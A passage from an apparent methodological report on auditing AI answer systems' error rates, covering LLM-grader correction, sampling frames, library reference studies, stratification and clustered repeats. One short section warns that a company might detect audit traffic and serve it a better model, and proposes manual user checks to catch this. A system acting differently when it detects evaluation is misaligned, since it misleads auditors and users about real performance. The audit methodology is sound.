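*Noisy but Valid* (2026) takes a third approach, which is to test whether a system's error rate is below a limit. It estimates the grader's error rates from human labels and builds them into the test to control the chance of passing a system that should fail, even in small samples. Like Rogan-Gladen, it assumes that those error rates apply to the answers being audited.

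### How many answers to re-check

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) gives a formula for the size of the re-check sample. First work out *n*\*, the number of human grades that would give the desired precision without any automated ones. If the automated grader judges *N* answers, people need to re-check:

*n* = (1 − ρ²) / (1/*n*\* − ρ²/*N*)

For example, if ρ² is 0.7, then 65 human grades and 2,000 automated ones are as precise as 200 human grades.

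The automated grader in the 9.3% example, which detects 80% of errors and falsely flags 5% of right answers, has a ρ² of only 0.45. To match the precision of 1,000 human grades, a margin of about 1.8 points either way, people must re-check 576 answers if the grader judges 10,000, and 553 if it judges 100,000. The number never falls below *n*\*(1 − ρ²), which here is 550, however many answers the grader judges. Improving the grader would help far more than adding automated grades. A grader that detects 90% of errors and falsely flags 1% of right answers has a ρ² of 0.79, and people would need to re-check only about 220 answers.

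A grader also becomes less useful as the system it grades improves. For the grader that flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones, ρ² falls from 0.45 to 0.18 if only 2% of answers are wrong, because most of its flags are then false. Arawjo (2026) suggests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that automated grades are worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. By that rule, an auditor should drop this grader once the system gets accurate enough.

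Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades to calculate anything, but for most audits that minimum is far too low. At an error rate of 9.3%, 15 answers would include one or two wrong ones, which is hardly enough to show whether the grader can detect errors.

An automated grader's scores need correction even when they agree closely with human grades. When Arawjo simulated comparisons based on raw automated scores, the risk of finding a nonexistent difference was often highest where agreement with people was "almost perfect". The human grades that researchers collect to justify an automated grader are more useful when included in the estimate.

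The auditor can get a more precise estimate from the same number of human re-checks by re-checking a larger share of the flagged answers than of the passed ones. For the 80% and 5% grader, the best split of 500 re-checks is about 157 flagged answers and 343 passed ones. The auditor multiplies the error rate found in each group by that group's share of all answers, 12% for flagged and 88% for passed, and adds the results. This lowers the standard error from 0.96 to 0.83 points. Kim likewise suggests more human grading for the kinds of answer on which the automated grader predicts human verdicts badly, and finds that this can reduce the number of human grades needed by up to 13%.

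All these calculations need a value for ρ² before the audit begins, usually estimated from a small pilot. If the pilot overestimates ρ², the re-check sample will be too small, so it is wise to plan with a value somewhat lower than the pilot's estimate.

### Oumi's check of its own graders

Oumi hand-checked some of the automated grades in its audit of AI Overviews. It reports that HallOumi, its model for judging whether sources support an overview, made no false positive judgements and about 3% false negative ones on 25 accurate overviews. The 9% error rate depends on a separate model that judged whether answers were correct, and Oumi gives no such figures for that model.

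It isn't clear what Oumi counted to get 3%. One overview out of 25 is 4%, so the figure can't be a share of the overviews, but it may be a share of the claims in them. Oumi's diagrams show 4,876 claims in 1,609 overviews, or about three each, so 25 overviews would contain roughly 75 claims.

HallOumi's false-positive rate could still be substantial even though such a small sample contained no false positives. A false positive here is a supported answer that HallOumi flags as unsupported. Assuming that Oumi counted answers rather than claims, the chance of seeing no false positives in 25 answers is (1 − *s*)²⁵, where *s* is the false-positive rate. This falls to 5% when *s* is 11.3%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 11%. For 75 independent claims, the bound would be about 4%, but mistakes within one answer probably cluster, which would raise it.

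A false-flag rate of 11% would have a limited effect on Oumi's finding about sources. Oumi found an unsupported claim in 842 of 1,472 correct overviews, or 57%, and the Rogan-Gladen correction would lower this to about 52%, assuming that HallOumi detects every unsupported answer. False flags could affect the 9% error rate far more. Even if the correctness grader had also made no false flags on 25 correct answers, its false-flag rate could still be 9% or more, which would be enough to account for every error that Oumi reported.

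That is unlikely, since the *Times* found overviews that were plainly wrong, but Oumi could have ruled it out with a short manual check. If people had checked 299 randomly chosen right answers and found no false flags, the upper bound on the false-flag rate would have been 1%, and the corrected error rate would have been at least 8.1%. At two minutes an answer, the check would have taken about ten hours.

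## Which questions to sample

Better grading can't make up for a poor choice of questions. Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on a benchmark, and Google objected that the questions don't reflect what people search for. Librarians had a similar argument in the 1980s. Researchers who phoned library reference desks with test questions got correct answers from 34% to 94% of the time, and the choice of questions seems to explain much of that range.

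### Four target populations

An answer system can have several correct error rates, because an auditor can measure the rate across all questions asked, all distinct questions, the questions on one subject, or the questions where an error would cause harm.

Suppose users ask a million questions in a day. Twenty popular questions make up 600,000 of these, and the other 400,000 are all different. If the system gets 2% of its answers to the popular questions wrong and 15% of the rest, 7.2% of all its answers are wrong. But if each distinct question counts once, the error rate is about 15%, because the popular ones are only 20 of the 400,020. The 7.2% rate measures how often users get a wrong answer, while the 15% rate is a better guide for someone with an unusual question.

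Auditing one subject is usually easier because the auditor can hire graders who know the field, but the result applies only to that subject. The EBU and BBC's 45% figure, for example, covers only questions about the news.

Harmful errors may barely affect the overall error rate. Suppose 1% of questions concern matters such as drug doses, where a wrong answer could injure someone, and the system gets 20% of those wrong and 5% of the rest. The overall error rate is 5.15%, and it would fall only to 4.95% if the company fixed all the dangerous errors. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about ten dangerous ones, too few to reveal the problem, so the auditor has to sample them separately. The auditor should also select these questions by what the user asked. Selecting cases where someone was harmed would yield mostly wrong answers, and the error rate would approach 100% however good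 the system was.

### Where the questions can come from

Every available sampling frame leaves something out.

| Frame | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company logs | Nearly every question, with its answer and date | Conversations that the company has not kept |
| Search-trend lists | Real searches, open to anyone | Steady everyday searches, and rare or private ones |
| Donated user histories | Real questions in context, with follow-ups | People who won't share, and chats they delete first |
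| Public chat collections | Many real conversations | Most users of the product under audit, and recent questions |
| Expert-written questions | Important subjects, with careful reference answers | Whatever the experts didn't think of, and users' own wording |
| Benchmarks | The same test for every product | Ambiguous questions and, often, easy ones |

Company logs are the best sampling frame for most purposes, but they need cleaning. In *Peer review of chat reference transcripts*, Pomerantz, Luo and McClure (2006) evaluated a service that let people in North Carolina ask librarians questions by online chat. The software had stored 3,412 transcripts in four and a half months, and the researchers removed 336 that staff had labelled as tests. Staff had not labelled tests consistently, and the researchers later found seven more among the transcripts they had already sent out for review. An AI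 company's log probably also contains the company's own tests, along with questions from bots and other auditors.

Search-trend lists over-represent topics that have suddenly become popular, often sport. WildChat, a public collection of chats, is skewed differently because its users came from a website for developers.

Donated histories could be much better than either, depending on how the auditor finds the donors. The auditor could recruit people at random, as the most accurate of the vaccination surveys did, and pay them to share their chats. Some would still refuse, and others would first delete conversations about their health, money or relationships, which are among the subjects where errors matter most.

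### What outsiders can get by law

The European Union's Digital Services Act may give outsiders some access to company logs. It lets researchers request data from search engines and online platforms that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". The Commission announced ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, 2026).

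The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) describe two ways for researchers to get data. Article 40(12) covers data that is already public on the service's interface, which is of little use for sampling questions because people's chats aren't public. Article 40(4) allows "vetted" researchers to apply for data that is not public, which could include logs. They must belong to a research institution, have no commercial interests in the work, disclose their funding and publish the results free of charge. A newspaper working with a start-up, as the *New York Times* did with Oumi, would probably not qualify.

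The research must also concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as risks to public health, elections or consumer protection. A general error rate isn't on the list, so an auditor would have a stronger case for requesting questions on one subject, such as health or elections, than questions on all subjects.

A national regulator has 80 working days, about 16 weeks, to decide on an application, and can take longer if it gives reasons. The company can then ask for changes. It can't refuse automatically on commercial grounds, but those grounds can lead to tighter security conditions. Researchers might have to work inside a secure system that they can't copy data out of, which seems likely for chat logs full of personal details. The delay would make only questions about current events go stale, because an auditor can put other old questions to the current product.

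It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its users there. They argue that the ordinary chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If researchers could get only the questions that triggered a web search, the measured error rate would probably be too low for ChatGPT as a whole, because models make more factual errors when they can't search.

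Few outsiders have tested these rights so far. In May 2026 regulators were still meeting companies to help launch the first requests from vetted researchers (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to study whether AI Overviews take clicks from news sites, but not whether they are accurate.

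### Blocked and recognised audits

After choosing good questions, an auditor still has to submit them to the product, usually with software. Companies can block this by requiring proof that the user is human, limiting the number of questions per account, or forbidding automated use in their terms of service.

Blocking leaves some questions unanswered, and the missing answers may have a different error rate from the rest. Suppose an auditor gets answers to 80% of the questions and finds 9% of those answers wrong. The true error rate across all the questions could be anywhere from 7.2%, if all the missing answers would have been right, to 27.2%, if all of them would have been wrong. It is probably far from both extremes, but the usual margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty.

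A company could also recognise the audit and send its questions to a better model. Thousands of questions sent at even intervals from a new account don't look like a person's. Even if the company doesn't switch models, a product that adapts to a user's location or past chats may give a new account different answers from those its regular users get.

A useful check is to have ordinary users ask a few hundred of the same questions, chosen at random, by hand from their own accounts. If the answers they get are wrong much more or less often than those the software gets, the automated results don't represent normal use.

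### The 55 percent rule

Library researchers avoided recognition by using disguise. In a study published in 1986, Peter Hernon and Charles McClure had students pose as library users at 26 US libraries and ask 15 prepared questions, all of which government documents could answer. Tewell (2010), in *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected*, reports that staff answered 241 of the 390 questions correctly, or 62%. Similar studies had found rates down to 50%. Hernon and McClure summed these results up as the "55 percent rule", which holds that reference librarians correctly answer about 55% of factual and bibliographic questions. (A bibliographic question asks about a particular publication, such as whether the library has it.)

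The 38% failure rate is higher than the share of people who got false information, because 30 of the 149 failures were "don't know" with no referral elsewhere. The rest were 96 wrong answers and 23 false claims that the library didn't have a suitable source.

The larger problem is that most people don't ask librarians questions like these. Whitlatch (1989), in *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services*, sampled every fifth request at five academic libraries in California and asked both the user and the librarian to fill in a questionnaire. Only 11.3% of the requests were factual and 18.0% bibliographic. The other 70.7% were mostly for material on a subject or help with using the library. These shares are rough, since the libraries volunteered and only 257 of the 397 sampled requests produced a matching pair of questionnaires.

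If the same shares applied at Hernon and McClure's libraries, their 62% accuracy figure would cover only 29% of requests. Accuracy across all requests could range from 18%, if librarians failed at all the others, to 89%, if they succeeded at all of them. Asking more questions of the same two kinds would not narrow that range.

It is hard even to guess which end is more likely. Hernon and McClure thought factual and bibliographic questions were among the easier kinds, but Whitlatch's librarians rated factual questions as less routine than others. About 79% of users with a factual question found everything they needed, compared with 63% of those with a subject question. But 11% of the factual group found nothing at all, compared with 4% of the subject group. So factual questions look easier if only complete success counts, and harder if partial success counts too. (Only 28 people were in the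 factual group.)

Disguised students may also have gotten worse service than real users because they gave librarians few hints and didn't suggest where to look. Whitlatch found that real users who told the librarian how well an answer met their needs tended to get better results. AI audits have the same weakness if auditors ask only one question in each chat, because a real user might ask a follow-up that exposes a mistake or leads to a better answer.

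### How filtering produces a middling score

The 55 percent rule may partly result from how researchers built their tests. *Whatever happened to “Always Cite the Source?”* (Agosto and Anderton, 2007) describes Andrew Hubbertz's argument that researchers commonly dropped questions that nearly everyone or nearly no one answered correctly. The remaining questions were bound to produce a score somewhere in the middle.

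Suppose a library's users ask 100 questions. Librarians have a 95% chance of answering each of 40 easy ones correctly, a 55% chance for 40 medium ones and a 10% chance for 20 hard ones. Their true accuracy is 62%, but a researcher who drops the easy and hard questions will report 55%. If training then makes half the medium questions easy, true accuracy rises to 70%, but a researcher who filters the questions again will still report 55%.

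AI benchmarks often use similar filters. SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified, for example, left out questions that were easy for models. This makes it easier to tell good models apart, but it also makes the score a poor guide to how often users get a wrong answer.

Researchers who chose easy or hard questions got results very different from the 55 percent rule. Agosto and Anderton phoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada with five simple questions, such as the date of Valentine's Day, and got correct answers 93.6% of the time. They cite a study that tested 21 Canadian libraries with questions about matters in the news, including whether it was legal to sell a certain petrol additive, and found an accuracy rate of 34.2%.

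### Real questions from library users

Once libraries began answering questions by chat, researchers could use stored transcripts to grade the answers to real questions. *Not Dead Yet!* (Radford and Connaway, 2013) drew random samples of 850 chat sessions from 2004 to 2006 and 560 from 2010. In the earlier sample, 78% of answers to factual questions were correct and complete and cited a source, rising to 90% in 2010.

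Those percentages seem to leave some questions out. The earlier sample contained 243 factual questions, but 141 good answers are 78% of only about 181. For 2010, the sample contained 179 factual questions, but 151 good answers are 90% of about 168. There may be a good reason for this, such as users disconnecting before they got an answer. But if every missing question counted as a failure, the rates would be 58% and 84%, which would make the earlier service look much worse and the improvement larger.

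The difference between 55% and 90% doesn't show that librarians improved, because the studies used different questions, libraries and decades, and chat librarians could search the web while the user waited. Radford and Connaway also graded more strictly by requiring a citation, which makes their high scores more impressive. Agosto and Anderton's librarians cited a source, even partly, in only 38 of 125 calls, so their 93.6% would have been at most 30% under that rule.

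According to Pomerantz and colleagues, Saxton and Richardson's 2002 study took a random sample of real questions from reference desks, defined a correct answer much as Hernon and McClure had, and found over 90% accuracy. This suggests that the prepared questions made librarians look considerably worse than they were, but neither study tested the same librarians on both kinds of question, so it isn't proof.

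The prepared questions were still useful for comparisons. Every library in Hernon and McClure's study got the same 15, so the study could fairly compare one library with another. A benchmark can likewise compare AI products, or two versions of one product. Oumi's finding that errors fell from 15% to 9% is good evidence that AI Overviews improved on questions like SimpleQA's, even if neither figure is the error rate for real searches.

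### Three questions at the tax office

A recent government audit shows how much a result can depend on a single question. Between February and May 2025, staff of the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the US tax service, posed as taxpayers on 91 unannounced visits to the service's walk-in offices. They received full assistance on 61 visits, but the answers were wrong on 28 of those (46%), according to TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026).

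Each visitor asked one of three questions. Of the 28 errors, 20 were on the question about a newly married person whose joint tax refund might go towards a spouse's old tax debt. The other two questions, about selling a home and about a tax credit for college costs, had four errors each.

TIGTA does not report how often its staff asked each question. If they asked each about 20 times, nearly every answer to the refund question was wrong, as were about a fifth of the answers to the other two. The 46% error rate would then depend largely on how often staff asked each question. If taxpayers with one of these three problems asked about the refund only 5% of the time, the error rate would be about 24%.

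The 61 visits also exclude 19 visits in which an employee, often a greeter at the front desk, gave a brief answer that was incomplete or inaccurate. Including these would raise the error rate to 47 out of 80, or 59%. On the remaining 11 visits, the office was closed or a guard refused entry.

TIGTA chose the offices because it had staff nearby, and it says that results from such a judgmental sample "cannot be used to project to the population." It was right not to apply its error rate to the more than 925,000 people the offices helped that filing season. Doing so would have implied that 425,000 of them had received bad advice, when many had come for something else, such as proving their identity or getting a copy of their tax records.

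The test was still useful, because finding a fault that needs fixing takes far less evidence than estimating how common it is. The test showed that employees did not always use the software that would have led them to the right answer, and managers agreed to more training and automatic reminders.

### What a large non-random sample is worth

An auditor who can't draw questions at random may hope to make up for it with a very large collection. The identity that Bradley and colleagues used for the vaccination surveys shows how badly this can go. It comes from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. If *f* is the fraction of the population in the sample, it reads:

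error = *ρ* × √( (1 − *f*) / *f* ) × *σ*

As before, *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured quantity, and *ρ* is its correlation with being in the sample. The formula holds however the sample was chosen, because it only rearranges the difference between the sample and population averages.

It also gives the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. A simple random sample of *m* items has an average squared error of about *σ*² / *m*. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error cancels *σ* and leaves:

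*m* = *f* / (1 − *f*) × 1 / *ρ*²

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. Survey data implied a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to the survey. Suppose 2.3 million of the 230 million eligible voters had stated a preference, with the same correlation. Then *f* is 0.01, *f* / (1 − *f*) is about 0.0101, and 1 / *ρ*² is 40,000. Multiplying the last two gives *m* = 404. An estimate from the 2.3 million responses would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

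If half of voters supported Trump, a correlation of 0.005 would mean that his supporters were about 10% less likely to respond than other voters, which is plausible. Even this small correlation produces an error of 2.5 percentage points, while the textbook margin of error for 2.3 million responses is less than 0.1 points.

The first section's example of shared chatbot answers is worse. The auditor had a million answers out of a billion, so *f* is only 0.001, and the same correlation makes them about as informative as 40 random answers. If 9% of all answers are wrong, users need only be about 1.6 times as likely to share a wrong answer as a right one to produce that correlation.

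An auditor cannot calculate *ρ* from the sample alone, because the sample contains no information about what it left out. Pollsters can later check their estimates against the election result, but auditors have no equivalent figure for a chatbot's true error rate. An auditor with a donated collection can at least publish the estimated error rate for several plausible values of *ρ*. A few hundred answers drawn at random from the company's log would usually give a better estimate.

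The identity can't correct a benchmark score either, because *ρ* describes how a sample was selected from a population, and SimpleQA's questions didn't come from Google's traffic.

### From 9% to tens of millions

The claim that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour is based on that kind of projection. The *New York Times* published the claim, which beSpacific quotes in *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, and other outlets published their own estimates. TechSpot reported more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, which is 10% of all searches. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed that half of searches show an overview and estimated 225 billion wrong answers a year, or about 26 million an hour.

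These figures depend on the number of searches, the share that show an overview, and the share of those overviews that are wrong. The number of searches, about 570 million an hour, comes from Google and is the most reliable of the three. The table shows how many overviews would be wrong each hour for different values of the other two.

| Share of searches with an overview | 3% wrong | 9% wrong | 15% wrong |
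|---|---|---|---|
| 13.7% | 2 million | 7 million | 12 million |
| 50% | 9 million | 26 million | 43 million |
| 100% | 17 million | 51 million | 86 million |

Xu and colleagues' figure of 13.7% is for trending searches. The share was much higher for searches phrased as questions, so it depends on what people type. Ortiz also considers the hourly figures hard to estimate precisely. The 100% row is certainly too high, but TechSpot's figure depends on it.

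Even if we knew the share with an overview, the error rate would still be uncertain. Short factual questions like SimpleQA's may be a small part of what people ask Google, as they were in Whitlatch's libraries. If they account for 11% of overviews and Oumi's 9% error rate is exactly right for them, the error rate for all overviews could be anywhere from 1% to 90%, depending on how often the other overviews are wrong. Both extremes are implausible, but Oumi's data can't rule them out.

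Google's spokesman was therefore right that the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google," as Chandler quotes him. The real error rate isn't necessarily lower, though, because AI Overviews may do worse on the breaking news, ambiguous questions and requests for advice that the benchmark leaves out. The claim of "tens of millions an hour" could easily be true. If AI Overviews appear on half of searches, an error rate of 3.5% would be enough to produce 10 million wrong answers an hour.

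A random sample of all searches would give the hourly figure directly. Suppose Google drew 10,000 searches from its log and found that 60 of them, or 0.6%, produced a wrong overview. Multiplying that rate by 570 million searches an hour gives 3.4 million wrong overviews an hour, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.6 to 4.3 million. Google would not need to estimate the share of searches with an overview or assume anything about the kinds of question people ask, because the sample would already reflect both.

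## Drawing the sample and choosing its size

An auditor with a good sampling frame still has to decide how to draw from it and how many answers to grade. Suppose an AI system answered a million questions last month. Of these, 60% were about simple facts, 30% about health and money, and 10% about breaking news. The system got 3% of the simple fact questions wrong, 10% of the health and money questions, and 30% of the breaking news questions. Its true error rate was 0.6 × 3% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%, or 7.8%, but the auditor doesn't know any of these error rates yet.

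The easiest design is a simple random sample. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error is 1.7 percentage points. About 100 of the answers will concern breaking news, but the number could easily be 85 or 115 by chance, and a sample with too much breaking news will tend to overstate the error rate.

Stratified sampling removes the chance error that comes from drawing too many or too few answers from any one group. The auditor sorts the log into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Taking 600, 300 and 100 answers, in proportion to the size of the groups, lowers the margin of error to 1.6 percentage points. The gain is small because differences between the groups account for only 9% of the variance. The rest is within the groups, since knowing that a question is about breaking news doesn't reveal whether the answer is wrong.

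### Weighting by the chance of selection

Stratifying also lets the auditor take more answers from a small group. Suppose the auditor grades 300 answers from each group and finds 9, 30 and 90 wrong. The pooled sample then has 129 wrong answers out of 900, or 14.3%, which is nearly twice the true rate because breaking news makes up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the questions.

The remedy is to weight each answer by one over its chance of selection, a rule that Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952:

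estimated error rate = (1/*N*) × the sum of *y* / *π* over the sampled answers

Here *N* is the number of answers in the log, *y* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and *π* is an answer's chance of being selected. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, describe the weight 1/*π* as the number of population items that a sampled item represents.

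| | Simple facts | Health and money | Breaking news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the log | 600,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| Wrong answers in the sample | 9 | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong answers they stand for | 18,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The bottom row adds up to 78,000 wrong answers in a million, which is 7.8%.

The same rule works when every item has a different chance of selection. Suppose a log lists each distinct question once, with a count of how often people asked it. An auditor who selects questions in proportion to their counts can take a plain average of the results, because popular questions are already more likely to be selected. If the auditor instead gives every question the same chance, they have to weight the results by the counts. Xu and colleagues found AI Overviews on 13.7% of searches when they gave equal weight to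 each time they ran a search, and 16.0% when they gave equal weight to each distinct search.

Weighting cannot correct for items that have no chance of selection. If the company removed all breaking news from the log before sharing it, the estimate would be 5.3%, and none of the sampled answers would represent the missing ones. Taking, say, every thousandth entry from a random starting point gives each entry a known chance of selection, so the estimate is unbiased. But Dagdoug and Haziza point out that two neighbouring entries can never both be in the sample, which rules out the usual unbiased estimate of the variance.

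### Neyman allocation

Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide a sample among groups to get the most precise overall estimate. The number of answers from each group should be proportional to the group's size multiplied by its standard deviation, which for right-or-wrong verdicts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). For 1,000 answers:

| Group | Share of questions | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Answers to grade |
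|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 60% | 0.171 | 0.102 | 430 |
| Health and money | 30% | 0.300 | 0.090 | 378 |
| Breaking news | 10% | 0.458 | 0.046 | 192 |

Breaking news gets nearly twice its proportional share because its answers are the hardest to predict. But the overall margin of error falls only to 1.5 points, from 1.7 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample of about 1,270 would be equally precise.

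| Design for 1,000 answers | Margin for the overall rate | Margin for breaking news |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random | ±1.7 points | about ±9 points |
| Proportional | ±1.6 points | ±9.0 points |
| Neyman | ±1.5 points | ±6.5 points |
| Equal numbers from each group | ±1.5 points | ±4.9 points |

Sampling equal numbers from each group does almost as well as Neyman allocation for the overall error rate and better for breaking news. An auditor who plans to publish a rate for each group should probably use equal numbers, as long as there are only a few groups and none is tiny.

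Stratification can help far more when groups explain more of the variation. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures the relevance of its search results. Pinterest groups searches by subject and popularity and uses Neyman allocation to divide the sample among the groups. With 2,000 searches, this reduced the standard deviation by nearly half, from 0.184 to 0.096. Most of the variation in relevance was between searches, largely because of their subject and popularity. For proportional sampling to achieve the same gain for an error rate, the groups would have to explain almost three-quarters of the variance in whether answers are wrong, and topics rarely predict errors that well.

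*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) shows that when auditors re-check a sample of an automated grader's verdicts, they should draw it from groups that differ in how the grader errs, rather than in the answers' error rates. If the grader is too harsh on health questions and too lenient on news, for example, it makes sense to re-check the two separately.

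### How many answers to grade

For a simple random sample, the number of answers needed for a 95% margin of plus or minus *e* is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

At an error rate of 7.8%, a margin of 2 points requires a sample of about 690 answers, 1 point requires 2,760, and half a point requires 11,050. Neyman allocation would reduce the sample for a 1-point margin to about 2,180. The size of the log hardly matters. For a 1-point margin, the sample sizes for a log of a million answers and a log of a billion differ by fewer than ten answers.

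The auditor has to guess *p* in advance. Assuming 50% is always safe, but it requires grading 9,604 answers for a margin of 1 point, more than three times as many as necessary here. A somewhat pessimistic guess, such as 12%, reduces that to about 4,060.

Each group with its own published error rate needs its own sample-size calculation. Measuring the 30% rate for breaking news to within 3 points takes about 900 answers on breaking news alone.

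For rare faults, a margin of error in percentage points can be misleading. A margin of 1 point is useless if the fault occurs in 0.1% of answers. To measure a rare fault to within a fifth of its true rate, the auditor needs a sample containing about 96 cases, however rare the fault is. That takes about 9,500 answers if the rate is 1%, and 96,000 if it is 0.1%.

### Answers that come in clusters

These formulas assume that answers are independent. Answers to the same question aren't, because a system that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. The EBU and BBC audit, for example, asked each assistant its 30 core questions about 23 times each.

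The design effect measures the cost of this. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who in 1965 gave this approximation for clusters of equal size:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of answers in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between two answers in the same cluster. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise estimate. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect.

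Suppose *r* is 0.1. Asking 30 questions about 23 times each produces about 680 answers, but the design effect is about 3.2, so the effective sample size is only about 215. A measured error rate of 20% then has a margin of 5.3 points, compared with 3.0 for 680 independent answers. Asking the same 30 questions ten times as often would raise the effective sample size only to about 290, and no number of repeats could raise it above 300 (30 / 0.1).

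The 0.1 is an assumption, and the correlation is often much higher. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) put 120 prompts to four models five times each to measure how often they named a particular estate agent, car seller or insurance broker. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 answers were only as precise as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, builds about 45 questions from each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule was about 0.9 and the design effect about 40, which widened the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5. The correlation in the EBU and BBC audit is probably lower than it would be for exact repeats, since the wording, language and journalist varied. But at 0.258, its 680 answers would be only as precise as about 103 independent ones.

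Correcting for clustering can even change a study's conclusion. Żatuchin used nine prompts in both English and a local language. The models named someone in 36.7% of the English answers and 15.6% of the local-language answers. If all 360 answers were independent, that gap would be 4.7 standard errors, which is very strong evidence of a difference. After correcting for clustering, Żatuchin got a p-value of 0.074, which isn't strong enough evidence to settle whether the rates differ.

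With so few clusters, the correction is unreliable. *Position* (2025), a paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova on small AI evaluations, found that standard confidence intervals fail on small sets of clustered questions. An auditor with 30 questions should add more before refining the formula.

### New questions or repeated ones

An answer system can answer the same question correctly in the morning and incorrectly in the afternoon. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, describes each response as one draw from a distribution and recommends repeating every query. Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews for the same search on different days, and only 0.06% of the pairs had identical text. But different wording can convey the same facts, so the error rate may be much more stable than the text.

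The variance of an error rate has two parts. Let *σ*ᵦ² be the variance between questions, which is large if some questions are much harder than others. Let *σ*𝓌² be the average variance within a question, from one run to the next. If the auditor asks *n* questions *R* times each:

variance = *σ*ᵦ² / *n* + *σ*𝓌² / (*nR*)

The correlation *r* is the share of the total variance that lies between questions, *σ*ᵦ² / (*σ*ᵦ² + *σ*𝓌²). Repeating the questions reduces only the contribution of the within-question variance, *σ*𝓌², to the variance of the estimated error rate. The table shows three ways to collect 1,000 answers when the error rate is 7.8% and *r* is 0.5.

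| Design | Margin for questions in general | Margin for these exact questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, once each | ±1.7 points | ±1.2 points |
| 200 questions, 5 times each | ±2.9 points | ±1.2 points |
| 40 questions, 25 times each | ±6.0 points | ±1.2 points |

The last column includes only the variation between runs, because the questions are fixed. The textbook formula gives 1.7 points for all three designs. For the second and third designs, that is too narrow if the estimate is meant to apply to questions in general, and too wide if it applies only to the questions on the list.

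Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested the textbook interval on 16 models that attempted 99 programming problems five times each. The interval was typically about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99 problems.

Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the margin for a fixed list is appropriate only if those particular questions matter, as in a driving theory test with a published list. Most readers of an audit want to know about questions in general. Even the margin for questions in general is too narrow for the EBU and BBC audit, because its 30 questions were not a random sample of news questions.

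If new questions cost nothing extra, it is always better to ask a new one than to repeat an old one. But a new question may need a reference answer, which can take much longer to prepare than an extra answer takes to grade. Zhou and colleagues give the best number of repeats:

*R* = √( (*σ*𝓌² / *σ*ᵦ²) × (cost of a new question / cost of another answer) )

Suppose *r* is 0.5, so the two variances are equal. If it takes 30 minutes to prepare a question and 2 minutes to collect and grade an answer, the best *R* is √15, or about 4. If the questions come from a log and need almost no preparation, the best *R* is 1. Running every question a second time is worthwhile only if preparing a question takes more than twice as long as collecting and grading an answer.

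Repeating questions narrows the interval less when a system is consistent. In the programming test, 80% of the problems were solved on either all five attempts or none, and even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's interval by only 14%. Assistants that search the web seem to vary more. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran 50 research questions 64 times each and found correlations between runs of the same question from 0.50, for GPT-5 with web search, to 0.74, for GPT-4o with web search. At 0.50, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by about 29%.

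Repeats are more useful for comparing two systems on the same questions. Difficult questions tend to be difficult for both systems, so much of the variation between questions cancels out. Wang found that most of the remaining variation was usually between runs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an analysis that ignores that two models answered the same problems can typically distinguish them only if their scores differ by at least 11 points. Pairing their results lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeats lowers it to between 2 and 4.

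An auditor who asks every question only once can't separate the two kinds of variance. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs are enough to estimate them, so a sensible plan is to ask most questions once and repeat a random subset.

### Time, place, language and account

A random sample from a company's log automatically draws from every day, country, language and type of account. Outsiders who submit their own questions have to choose which of these to include, and a narrow choice can bias the result just as a narrow set of questions can.

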